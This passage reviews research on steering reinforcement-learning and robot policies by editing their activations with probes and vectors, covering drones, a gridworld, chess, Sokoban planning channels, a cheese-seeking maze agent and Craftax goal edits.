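For an image classifier, the last arrow is missing.

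### States the probe has never met

Researchers usually collect a probe's training data by running the unedited agent. The more an edit changes the agent's behaviour, the less those data resemble the states that the edited agent reaches. If the unedited car never stops at an empty junction, the data contain no activations from that state, but an edit that continues for too long can stop the car there. The probe still returns a score, but its training never constrained that score. A wrong score can lead to a wrong edit, which can take the car into an even less familiar state.

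Models that imitate recorded driving have the same problem, which the traffic simulation paper *Flow-ERD* (2026) calls closed-loop covariate shift. Once such a model predicts from its own earlier outputs, its errors can lead it into situations the recordings don't cover.

Das and colleagues trained a second network to imitate their drone policy. The original policy avoided collisions in 99% of test episodes, but the copy did so in only 48%. They attribute most of the drop to covariate shift, though the copy was also a different kind of network.

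A researcher can reduce the problem by running the edited agent, labelling the states it reaches and retraining the probe with those states added to its data. The retrained probe will produce somewhat different edits, which will lead the agent to different states, so this may take several rounds. The extra labels are easy to get in a simulator. With a real car, getting them would mean recording the situations that a faulty edit produces.

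### Errors over an episode

Suppose an edited agent has a 1% chance at each step of taking a wrong action that ruins the episode, an error rate that would be excellent for most image classifiers. If the errors are independent, 60% of 50-step episodes remain intact (0.99⁵⁰), but only 13% of 200-step episodes do (0.99²⁰⁰). To keep 99% of 200-step episodes intact, the risk would have to fall to about one in 20,000 per step.

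An agent's errors are seldom independent, and the dependence can help or hurt. If one episode in ten carries a 10% risk of error at every step and the others carry none, the average risk at the start is 1%, yet about 90% of episodes remain free of errors after either 50 or 200 steps. Feedback increases the number of errors if the first mistake takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where all its later actions are wrong. With a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, about 11 of 50 actions will be wrong on average, and 114 of 200. A classifier with a 1% error rate would mislabel an average of 0.5 images in 50 and 2 in 200.

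Feedback can also repair mistakes. A driver who brakes late can then brake harder, and an edit that fails at one step may succeed at the next if there is still time. This may partly explain why the edits at the road junction prevented nearly every collision. The per-step calculation applies to irreversible actions.

### One edit or many

A classifier needs one edit per image. Tucker and colleagues made each edit in small steps, but all the steps for a photograph changed the same activation. For an agent, the researcher must also choose when to start editing, how often to repeat the edit and when to stop. If the researcher edits a driving agent's activations to warn it about another car, the editing has to stop once that car has gone, or the agent may wait at the junction indefinitely.

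A feed-forward policy computes its activations afresh at every step, so an edit lasts only through its effect on the environment, such as a change in the car's position. If the sensor fault continues, the next activation will lack the same fact, and the edit has to be repeated. A recurrent network also carries its memory from one step to the next, so an edit to that memory can last after the editing stops.

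Edits that add a fixed amount to an agent's memory at every step can build up. Suppose that one number in the memory keeps 90% of its value at each step. A single edit that adds 1 to this number will have shrunk to 0.35 after ten steps, but adding 1 at every step brings the total to 6.5 after ten additions, and it eventually approaches 10. An edit that looked modest in a one-step test could therefore become far too strong over an episode. Edits that move the probe's score to a target avoid this build-up, because each one only replaces what the memory has lost.

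Repeating an edit can do harm even when the policy has no memory. In one comparison, Das and colleagues added the same vector to a drone policy's activation at every step. They took the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. When the drones had to fly in a square formation, this edit raised the average formation error from 0.280 to 0.466 and cut the share of episodes without a collision from 99.5% to 22.3%, and no drone reached its goal safely. When the drones had to follow a speed profile instead, the same kind of edit caused no extra collisions and slightly reduced the error. Das and colleagues' own editing rule chooses a new edit at each step. They trained it by reinforcement learning because the value of an edit only becomes clear from what the drones do afterwards.

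Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested how long a single edit to a recurrent memory can last. They used a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will develop. It had a memory of 192 numbers and predicted the motion of two discs that bounce off each other. They edited the memory once to change one disc's velocity, then ran the model for 12 more steps without new observations.

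The edit moved the memory along four directions, which Liu and Chen took from differences between memories that matched except for one velocity. A formula used the discs' current state and the desired change to calculate how far to move along each direction. In two of three newly trained networks, the edited memory led to the intended future often enough to meet criteria set in advance. Random pushes of the same size failed in all three. In two of the three networks, directions fitted at the seventh step also worked when applied up to two steps earlier or later.

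The effect quickly spread from the four directions into the rest of the memory, so reversing the original push a few steps later would probably not undo the edit. Edits to a disc's position failed the controls, which included random pushes and edits for the wrong disc. The training data also included examples of changed velocities, which gave the velocity edits an advantage that most agents would lack.

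Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, followed single edits through three larger world models on three tasks: a survival game, a platform game and balancing a pole on a cart. As a best case, they replaced an activation with the one the network computes from the real observation. In one model of the platform game, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for the unedited model, so the advantage had shrunk from 24 points to 9. In all nine combinations of model and task, the replacement improved later predictions on average, but in five the benefit declined over time.

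Yao and colleagues restored individual parts of each model's state to their unedited values and measured how much of the benefit disappeared. In DreamerV3, the recurrent memory carried the edit forward. In DIAMOND, which generates images, the newest generated image carried it forward, much as an action does by changing the world. In STORM, which keeps a history of earlier states, the edit persisted in both ways.

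Edits without access to the real observation did much worse. Two of the study's ten methods used probes, and in 14 of their 18 tests the average gain over the eight later steps was negative or below half a percentage point. The largest gain from a probe was 2.3 points, about half the replacement's gain in the same setting. Yao and colleagues also trained one kind of edit on its effects up to four steps later, which helped most clearly in one model of the pole-balancing task.

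In both studies, a model ran on its own predictions. A real agent keeps receiving observations, which may support or counteract an edit. The blinded car received a new false report of an empty road at every step, so a single correction could not have lasted.

### When the label comes after the choice

A probe's labels can also fail in a way that has no counterpart in image classification. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show this in *Policy Gradient Steering* with a tiny gridworld. An agent starts on the left and has to reach a goal on the right by going above or below an obstacle. Its policy, a small feed-forward network trained only to reach the goal, takes the upper route in 43% of episodes. The task is to make the agent prefer one route without retraining the network.

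Labelling steps by the route the agent took gives no direction for an edit at the starting square. Suppose we label every step of the successful episodes "upper" or "lower" in this way and edit the activations towards the "upper" group. Every episode starts at the same square with the same observation, so a feed-forward network computes the same activation *h* each time. The episodes differ only because the agent then draws an action at random from the policy's probabilities. At the moment of decision, the difference between the two groups is therefore *h* − *h* = 0. A probe trained on that square would receive one input with two different labels, so its best possible output would be the frequency of each route.

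After the first move the activations do differ, since the agent is on a different square on each route. Pooling all the steps therefore gives a direction, but it separates being on the upper route from being on the lower one. It may even be harmful at the start. An agent on the upper route eventually has to move down to reach the goal, and an agent on the lower route has to move up, so activations from the upper route partly encode "go down".

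Poupart and colleagues compared several edits, choosing the strength of each on separate validation episodes. The table gives the probability of the route each edit was meant to favour, averaged over five fits.

| Method | Upper route favoured | Lower route favoured |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference between group means | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Gradient of a trained classifier | 0.45 | 0.56 |
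| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Further training of the policy's weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The results for the mean difference and the classifier are within the normal variation between fits. The classifier edit is closest to the 2022 method because it follows the gradient of a multi-layer probe, though in a single step. More steps would only have moved the activation further towards the activations for the upper squares.

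### Policy gradient steering

Poupart and colleagues' own method gets its direction from the actions instead of from the activations that follow them. For each recorded decision, it computes the gradient of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. This gradient shows how to change the activation to make that action more likely. The method multiplies it by how well things went afterwards and averages over all decisions:

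*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) ∇ₕ log *π*(*a* | *o*)

Here *G* is the total reward after the decision and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. The researcher then adds a multiple of *v* to the activation at every step. This is the same calculation that REINFORCE uses to train a policy, except that it adjusts an activation instead of the weights.

A small example shows why identical activations are no obstacle. Suppose the activation at the start consists of one score for "up" and one for "down", which give probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. The gradient that makes "up" more likely is (0.57, −0.57), and the one for "down" is (−0.43, 0.43). If the upper route earns +1 and the lower route −1, with a baseline of 0, multiplying each gradient by its reward gives (0.57, −0.57) and (0.43, −0.43). Both raise the score for "up", and their average is (0.5, −0.5).

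One successful episode for each route was enough to fit the vector. At the start square, the edit raised the probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73 and lowered the probability of moving down from 0.54 to 0.19. Because the edit adds the same vector everywhere, it also changed the agent's behaviour at the upper right corner, where the agent should move down to the goal. The probability of doing so fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while the probability of pointlessly moving up rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The average route became slightly longer, increasing from 4.36 to 4.51 moves.

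Poupart and colleagues used Maia, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given level. They fitted one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic and rewarding the correct move. On new puzzles, a single vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and all three together by about 2.2. Further training of the same layers worked about as well but changed 663,552 parameters, compared with 1,152 in the vectors. The combined gain suggests that the vectors share something, perhaps a general preference for forcing moves. The puzzles test single moves, so they don't show that Maia would win more games.

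The results in simulated football were mixed. In a team that relies on pressing its opponents, a vector meant to increase passing raised completed passes per match from 6.0 to 29.8, while a random vector of the same strength gave 5.6. The numbers varied widely between matches. In another team, a vector with the same purpose cut completed passes from 70 to 28. Vectors meant to help teams win back the ball barely changed how often they did so. Credit is harder to assign in football because winning the ball can depend on several players and many earlier actions.

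### Missing facts and new preferences

The gridworld result is compatible with the successful edits at the road junction. At the junction, a nearby car changes a working agent's activation before it chooses whether to go or stop, so the edits restored a fact the policy already used. In the gridworld, the agent already has complete and correct information. The researcher wants it to prefer one of two equally good routes, but nothing in the activation at the start corresponds to that preference.

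Before training a probe, a researcher can check whether the labels could supply a useful direction by comparing activations with opposite labels at the step where the agent decides. If the observations are the same and the network has no memory, the activations will be identical and the labels can't supply one. Outcome labels can still work in a recurrent agent that chose its route several steps before the junction, because its memory at the junction will differ depending on the route it chose.

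Activations from failed and successful episodes can also differ from the start when the outcome depends on the situation. Any probe trained to separate success from failure may then find a direction that mostly separates easy situations from hard ones.

### Probes that depend on the action

A mug's current height is often less useful to a robot than the height it will have after the next movement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of probes and edits for such future values. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, usually several at a time.

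Let *x* be the physical state, *z*(*x*) the policy's activation in that state, and *u* a sequence of movements. Let *q*(*x*, *u*) be the value of some quantity, such as the mug's height, after the robot has carried out *u* from *x*. Jeong and colleagues say that the quantity allows linear probing if there is a weight vector *w*(*u*) for each sequence such that, in every state,

*q*(*x*, *u*) = *z*(*x*) · *w*(*u*)

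The weights depend on the movements, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses the same weights for every input. The quantity *q* allows linear steering in a state *x* if there is a non-zero direction *d*(*x*) such that moving the activation further along it never lowers the expected value of *q* after the policy acts. This direction can differ from state to state.

The correct probe weights can depend on the action, including the weight on the constant term. Suppose that the activation *z* consists of a wheeled robot's sideways position, its heading (a small angle) and the constant 1, and that the probe predicts the robot's next sideways position. If the position is 0 and the heading is 0.2, driving forward by one metre moves the robot 0.2 metres to one side, and reversing by one metre moves it 0.2 metres to the other. The correct weights are (1, 1, 0) for driving forward and (1, −1, 0) for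 reversing. If the robot turns before it drives, the last weight is no longer zero. No single set of weights can predict all these outcomes, although *z* contains all the information about the robot's state that is needed to predict them.

The first of two theorems that Jeong and colleagues prove is that, for any finite set of quantities and any margin of error, some finite activation lets action-dependent linear probes predict all the quantities within that margin. The proof assumes that the laws of motion are smooth and depend linearly on the control inputs, the inputs are bounded, the starting states lie in a bounded region, and the time span is short enough. It constructs the weights from the "signature" of the movements, a list of totals that also records their order, such as how much turning came before how much driving. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a suitable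 activation.

The second theorem, on steering, assumes that the linear probe is exact and that the logarithm of each movement sequence's probability under the policy depends linearly on the activation through the signature. Under these assumptions, moving the activation along the direction derived from the probe never lowers the expected value of the quantity, *q*. The edit multiplies each sequence's probability by e^(*αq*), where *α* is the edit strength, and this favours sequences with higher *q*.

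Suppose a policy is equally likely to raise a mug by 2 centimetres or to leave it where it is. With *α* = 0.5, the edit multiplies the probability of lifting by e, or about 2.7, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of lifting becomes 73%, and the expected rise goes from 1 centimetre to 1.46. As *α* grows, the expected value increases at a rate equal to its variance across the policy's possible movements. If every movement has the same result, the variance is zero and the edit changes nothing. The edit also cannot produce a movement to which the policy gives zero probability. In a simulation of the wheeled robot with 671 possible movements, stronger edits shifted the expected sideways position as predicted, but could not shift it beyond the position that the most extreme movement would produce.

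### Tests on a robot policy

Jeong and colleagues then tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations. Its movements are a fixed function of its activation, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In the simulated task, a robot arm had to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. The researchers restored the simulator to each of 404 recorded states and tried the policy's own sequence of eight movements and 31 variations on it. Collecting such data outside a simulator would be much harder because the real world can't be restored to an earlier state.

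The probes were scored by the share of variation they explained in episodes kept out of training. A static probe, which reads the mug's present height, explained 96% of the variation in the white mug's current height but only 64% of the variation in its height after the movements. Adding a term that depends on the movements raised the latter figure to 95%. For the other mug, it rose from 62% to 96%. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better.

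Most of this gain came from having the probe predict the change in height, not from telling it which movements the robot would make. A linear probe that predicted the change from the activation alone reached 0.92 for both mugs. The policy computes its movements from that activation, and the other candidates were variations on those movements, so the activation largely determined what the robot was about to do. Telling the probe the movements would probably matter more if the candidates differed more widely.

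Jeong and colleagues used the probe to calculate how each feature of the movements affects the mug, and the policy's final layers to calculate how each number in the activation affects those features. Multiplying the two results gives an edit direction for the current state. They compared this direction with the action-dependent probe's weights alone, the static probe's weights, and random directions. The table gives the median effect, in millimetres, of going from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive one. Positive numbers mean that the quantity moved in the intended direction.

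| Intended change | Derived direction | Action-dependent weights alone | Static probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the gripper | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| Raise the white mug | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Raise the yellow-and-white mug | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Bring the white mug to its plate | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Bring the yellow-and-white mug to its plate | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
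| Bring the gripper to the white mug | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Bring the gripper to the yellow-and-white mug | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

Stronger edits along the derived direction steadily increased the quantity in 138 of 140 test states, and the direction worked about as well as one calculated by trying out changes in the simulator. This is strong evidence that the direction is right locally, but the researchers chose states in which the movements made the most difference, and the edits affected only eight movements of a single task.

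The static probe's direction moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way, although the probe read their present values well. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the policy compensates for what the activation encodes. If an edit makes the activation resemble one from a scene with a higher mug, the policy may lower the mug to bring it to the usual height. That would be a failure if the edit was meant to raise the mug, but the desired behaviour if it was meant to correct the policy's perception. For example, someone who edits "a car is near" into a driving agent's activations wants the agent to respond to the car, not to bring it closer.

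Finally, the researchers let the edited policy run for 2.4 seconds and recomputed the direction each of the six times it planned new movements. In the episode they show, the gripper ended 11.8 centimetres from the white mug without an edit, 9 centimetres away with an edit towards the mug and 20 centimetres away with an edit in the opposite direction. When they aimed the edit at the yellow-and-white mug instead, the gripper ended about 3 centimetres closer to it, but the policy still headed for the white mug, which the task required it to move first.

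## Editing plans, goals and board states in game-playing networks

Jeong and colleagues' edits changed the next few movements of a robot arm. In the puzzle game Sokoban, Bush and colleagues used probe weights to change the route an agent followed for a whole episode, and checked whether the agent still solved the puzzle. Games suit this kind of experiment because the researcher knows the rules and can tell which alternative routes would work.

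### A puzzle agent with a map in its memory

A Sokoban level is an 8 by 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by stepping into it. It can't pull a box, and it can't push one into a wall or another box, so a box in a corner stays there. The agent earns 10 points for finishing the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

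The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) with three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure. After 250 million steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before. Because the memory has the same layout as the board, a researcher who wants to change what the network stores about one square knows which 32 numbers to edit in each layer.

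For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the side from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The probe for a layer reads only the 32 numbers at one square and has 32 weights for each value, or 160 in all, with the same weights used for every square. Larger probes that also read the eight neighbouring squares did barely better, so the network seems to store this information at the square it concerns.

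When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in an episode, these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and blocked routes disappear. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra updates. These results suggest that the network represents a plan, but only editing that representation can show whether the agent acts on it.

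### Sending the agent the long way round

To make the network represent a square as having a particular value, Bush and colleagues added that value's probe weights to the layer's memory at that square. They tested this on two sets of levels, each with a short and a long solution. The solutions differ in the agent's path to the part of the board that holds the boxes in one set, and in the route along which it pushes a box to its target in the other. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. At every step, they added the weights for "never" at the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had passed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way.

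Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight rotated and reflected versions. The researchers repeated the test with five separately trained probes, and with five sets of random weights scaled to a similar length. The table gives the average success rate in percent, with the standard deviation across the five repetitions in brackets.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
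|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The trained probes outperformed random weights in every case, but the random weights did surprisingly well. At layer three, they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five random sets must have sent the agent along the long path in more than 60% of levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two paths, so a disturbance that puts the agent off the short one can be enough to make it take the long one. The box results at layer three are the most convincing, because random weights almost never worked there. The box results at layer one are the weakest, because the trained probes' lead of 25 points is less than twice the spread among the random ones.

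These probes learned from labels for the agent's future behaviour. Labels of this kind gave Poupart and colleagues no useful direction in their gridworld, where the agent chose its route by a random draw. The trained Sokoban agent always takes its highest-scoring action and works out much of its route before it moves, so its memory contains information that corresponds to the labels.

Bush and colleagues scaled the probe's weights by a range of strengths and found that edits succeeded most often at intermediate strengths. Editing two or three squares of the long route instead of one helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones, presumably because the larger total change produced activations that the network never normally computes. Leaving out the "never" edits reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's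 path largely by ruling squares out, and plans box routes more by extending them in a direction.

In a third set of 200 levels, the obvious first move is to push a box onto the target next to it, at the mouth of a corridor. This blocks the agent's way to another box and target at the far end, so it can't finish. The unedited agent failed all of these levels, but it solved the vast majority when the researchers held it still for a few steps first. Bush and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from an edit, writing "the agent will step in here" at the corridor's mouth, "a box will leave here sideways" at the first box, or both. At suitable strengths, the edits let the agent solve levels it had failed. In layer two, the edit at the corridor's mouth worked very well, while the edit at the box did no better than random weights. In layer three, the edit at the box worked much better than the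 one at the mouth.

This experiment comes closer than the detours to the human assistance Tucker and colleagues wanted, because the edit improved the agent's play. But the assistance is different in kind, because choosing these edits required knowing part of the solution, while reporting an unseen car requires knowing only one fact about the road.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated the detour experiments on three smaller or plainer networks. One had a single recurrent layer, updated nine times per move, and solved 84.9% of new levels. In this network, edits to the agent's path worked very well, and edits to box routes worked somewhat less well but still much better than edits with random weights.

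Another network had nine layers and updated each only once per move. It solved 94.2% of new levels. The probes worked well in only a few of its later layers, and the edits took effect only after the researchers multiplied the probe weights by four. Edits to the box plan were far more successful at layer six than at layer eight, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer eight. One possible reason is that several layers hold a copy of the box plan but only layer six changes it.

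The last network had a residual design, common in image classifiers, with 24 blocks and no memory. It also needed editing weights four times larger. Edits to both kinds of route succeeded at its first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later layers. The procedure therefore worked in a network without recurrence, but the editing strength and best layer were different, and a researcher could not have picked the best layer from the probes' accuracy.

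Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it. They first probed for the side from which the agent would next step onto each square, as in Sokoban, but found little sign of it. Probes could instead predict which squares the agent would step off within the next 16 moves. They predicted the direction it would take much better from a square together with its neighbours than from the square alone. The agent seemed to plan only as far as the next attractive object, such as a pill or an edible ghost, so a label that covered the rest of the episode didn't match what it stored. Bush and colleagues report no edits to this agent, so their editing result applies only to Sokoban.

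### A harder test on ordinary levels

The handcrafted levels each had a complete second solution for the agent to follow. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar edits without providing one. They trained a DRC of the same shape for two billion steps and took test positions from a standard collection of hard levels, which an agent can't solve by pushing each box to the nearest target. A probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves up to 50 steps ahead.

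Taufeeque and colleagues used the smallest shift that brings the probe's score up to a target, instead of adding the weights at a fixed strength, and made no edit if the score was already above the target. They also set the scores for the four other values to zero so that, for example, "up" no longer competed with "left". They report that edits on hard levels have no visible effect without this adjustment. They chose the target for each probe by trying several values, because a low target did nothing and a high one made the agent act at random.

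Their measure of success was also stricter in one way. At each of 8,000 recorded steps, they took three directions other than the one the agent was about to choose, edited the memory to favour each one separately, and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. This gave about 24,000 edits per probe. The "average" column gives the share of all edits that worked, and the "best case" column gives the share of steps at which at least one of the three worked.

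| Property edited | Average (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave the square | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave the square | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score because the agent often resisted a push that would have left a box stuck against a wall. That is a fair reason not to count every refusal as a failure of the edit, but three tries would raise the score anyway. If the tries succeeded independently, a 7.1% chance on each would produce at least one success in 19.8% of cases, close to the 20.7% observed. The same calculation gives 13.2% for the next target, as observed. For boxes, where roughly half of the edits worked, it gives 87%, slightly more than the observed 82.5%. The best-case column therefore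 adds little to the average one.

The two studies differ most on edits to the agent's own path, which succeeded in 98.8% of handcrafted levels for Bush and colleagues and in 7.1% of cases on hard levels for Taufeeque and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the size of the edits. Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short path at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent or box stood. The rest of the memory still described the old route, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradiction may explain some failures.

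The levels also differed in how good the alternatives to the agent's plan were. On a hard level, most departures from the plan are bad moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction reliably determined which one it took. In a nearly empty level, they guided the agent with box edits for four steps and then stopped, and the agent worked out a shorter route and took it. An edit seems to last when the new route is about as good as the old one, while a worse route requires continued editing.

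### How the network stores a route

A year later, several members of the same team looked inside the network for the representations the probes had been reading. They reported the results in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; this is Aaron Tucker, not the Mycal Tucker of the 2022 paper). Each layer has 32 numbers per square, which form 32 maps of the board, known as channels. The team inspected all 96 channels of the three layers and found that 59 hold parts of routes. In one such channel, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

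The labels were tested by clearing the stored values of the 59 path channels at each step, so that these channels held only newly computed values. This cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of cleared channels doesn't explain the difference between the path channels and the others.

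They then edited the channels directly, without a probe, and measured how often the agent took any of the alternative actions they aimed for.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels holding the next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7 |
| Channels holding the next action at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Channels for box and agent routes together | 88.1 |
| Channels for box routes | 86.3 |
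| Channels for the agent's route | 53.2 |
| Probe for box routes | 82.5 |
| Probe for the agent's route | 20.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't fully cause it, because the probes put weight on channels that merely correlate with the route as well as on the path channels. A probe that relies on sunlight to detect cars has the same problem. The evidence is strong for the agent's route, where direct edits worked more than twice as often as probe-based edits, and weak for boxes, where the gap is smaller than the combined margins of error. The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the probe scores are best-case results from 2024, measured on hard levels, while the later study mostly used levels of medium difficulty.

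The two highest scores also need careful interpretation because they come from editing the next-action channels. These channels feed almost directly into the output, so editing them amounts to choosing the agent's move for it. This would not help someone who wants to supply a fact or a goal and let the agent choose its moves.

The network's weights show how a route forms. At each update, the network copies a high value from one square to the next in the same direction, starting from the boxes and, in reverse, from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This mechanism probably explains why Bush and colleagues could set off a long detour by marking just one of its squares. Once the marked direction was the stronger one, the network filled in the rest. It would also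 explain why the agent in the nearly empty level returned to a better route as soon as the edits stopped, since the network kept extending and comparing routes at every step.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed part of this account by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one. The network thus chooses whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is usually the shorter one in ordinary levels.

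Some boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network uses separate channels for the next 10 or so moves and for later ones, and it moves the later plan into the short-term channels once the earlier push is over. An ordinary probe for "the next push from this square" reads both sets of channels. Editing along the probe's weights may therefore alter a plan for 30 moves ahead when the researcher wants to change the next move, although Taufeeque and colleagues didn't test this.

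Understanding the mechanism also led to an edit to the weights. A network trained on 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls, could follow a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15. On larger boards, the stored route faded before it reached its end. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. Larger factors eventually made the stored routes chaotic.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and the same way of extending routes. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. This way of storing routes therefore seems stable for this architecture and game, although researchers still have to find the relevant channels in each new network. It is unknown whether another architecture or game would produce anything similar.

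### A maze agent that pursues the wrong thing

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports an early attempt to change an agent's goal, whereas the Sokoban edits change how an agent reaches one. The agent, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner region of its training mazes. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, it sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where the paths to the two diverged.

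"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer mark where the cheese is. Replacing the values in these channels with values from a different maze changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, with a little other information.

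Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values, at the point in one channel that corresponds to a chosen place in the maze, could also pull the agent towards that place. The agent often went there, but some places were much harder to reach than others, and the edit worked worse the further a place lay from the usual path to the corner. Raising the value in all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also represent the cheese's position in ways that these edits missed.

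The cheese vector, which is the difference between the agent's activations for one maze with and without cheese, was computed without a probe. Subtracting it made moves towards the cheese much less likely in 100 mazes, but adding it did not change how likely those moves were. Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese from the agent, since in many mazes it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. If the vector encoded how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have made moves towards the cheese more likely.

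The cheese vector is a difference between two whole activations, so it encodes both the cheese and its position. Subtracting it erases cheese at only one place on the layer's map, which has 16 by 16 points and covers a maze of 25 by 25 tiles. The vector therefore works in another maze only if the cheese lies within about two tiles of its original position, a limit the researchers inferred from examples and didn't measure systematically. The Sokoban probe avoids this limit because its weights describe what a square looks like regardless of its position, and the researcher chooses where on the map to add them.

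A second vector, for the top right corner, transferred better between mazes. The researchers computed it by comparing an ordinary maze with a version whose path reaches higher into the corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. A vector from one maze often worked in others, where the corner is in the same place. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

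### An attempt to install new goals

Editing an agent's activations with probe weights has not yet given it a different goal. The clearest attempt used Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement on a list. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The experimenter trained linear probes to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing, then added the probe weights to its activations to try to make it switch goals.

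The edit did not make the agent pursue a different goal. The probes had been accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were equally accurate, because an agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what it should do next. The agent may react to its situation without storing a goal that an edit could replace, or it may store a goal in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect.

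The experimenter then trained copies of the agent further, each with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent was enough to make it do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This probably strengthened existing habits, such as attacking nearby cows, rather than redirecting any long-range planning. The method also needs a separate round of reinforcement learning for each goal, which editing activations is meant to avoid.

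Comparing these probes with probes on raw inputs could have warned researchers that edits might fail in Craftax. Probes on the memory did far better than probes on the board in Sokoban, where edits worked, but no better than probes on the raw input in Craftax, where edits failed. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison takes little effort and can be made before attempting any edit.

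### Networks that predict moves

Some game-playing networks learn from recorded games rather than from reward, much as a robot does in behaviour cloning. One is Maia, the chess network that Poupart and colleagues edited without a probe.

The best-known example is a network trained on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, to predict which move could legally come next. Probes with a hidden layer could still read from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty, and did so much better than linear probes.

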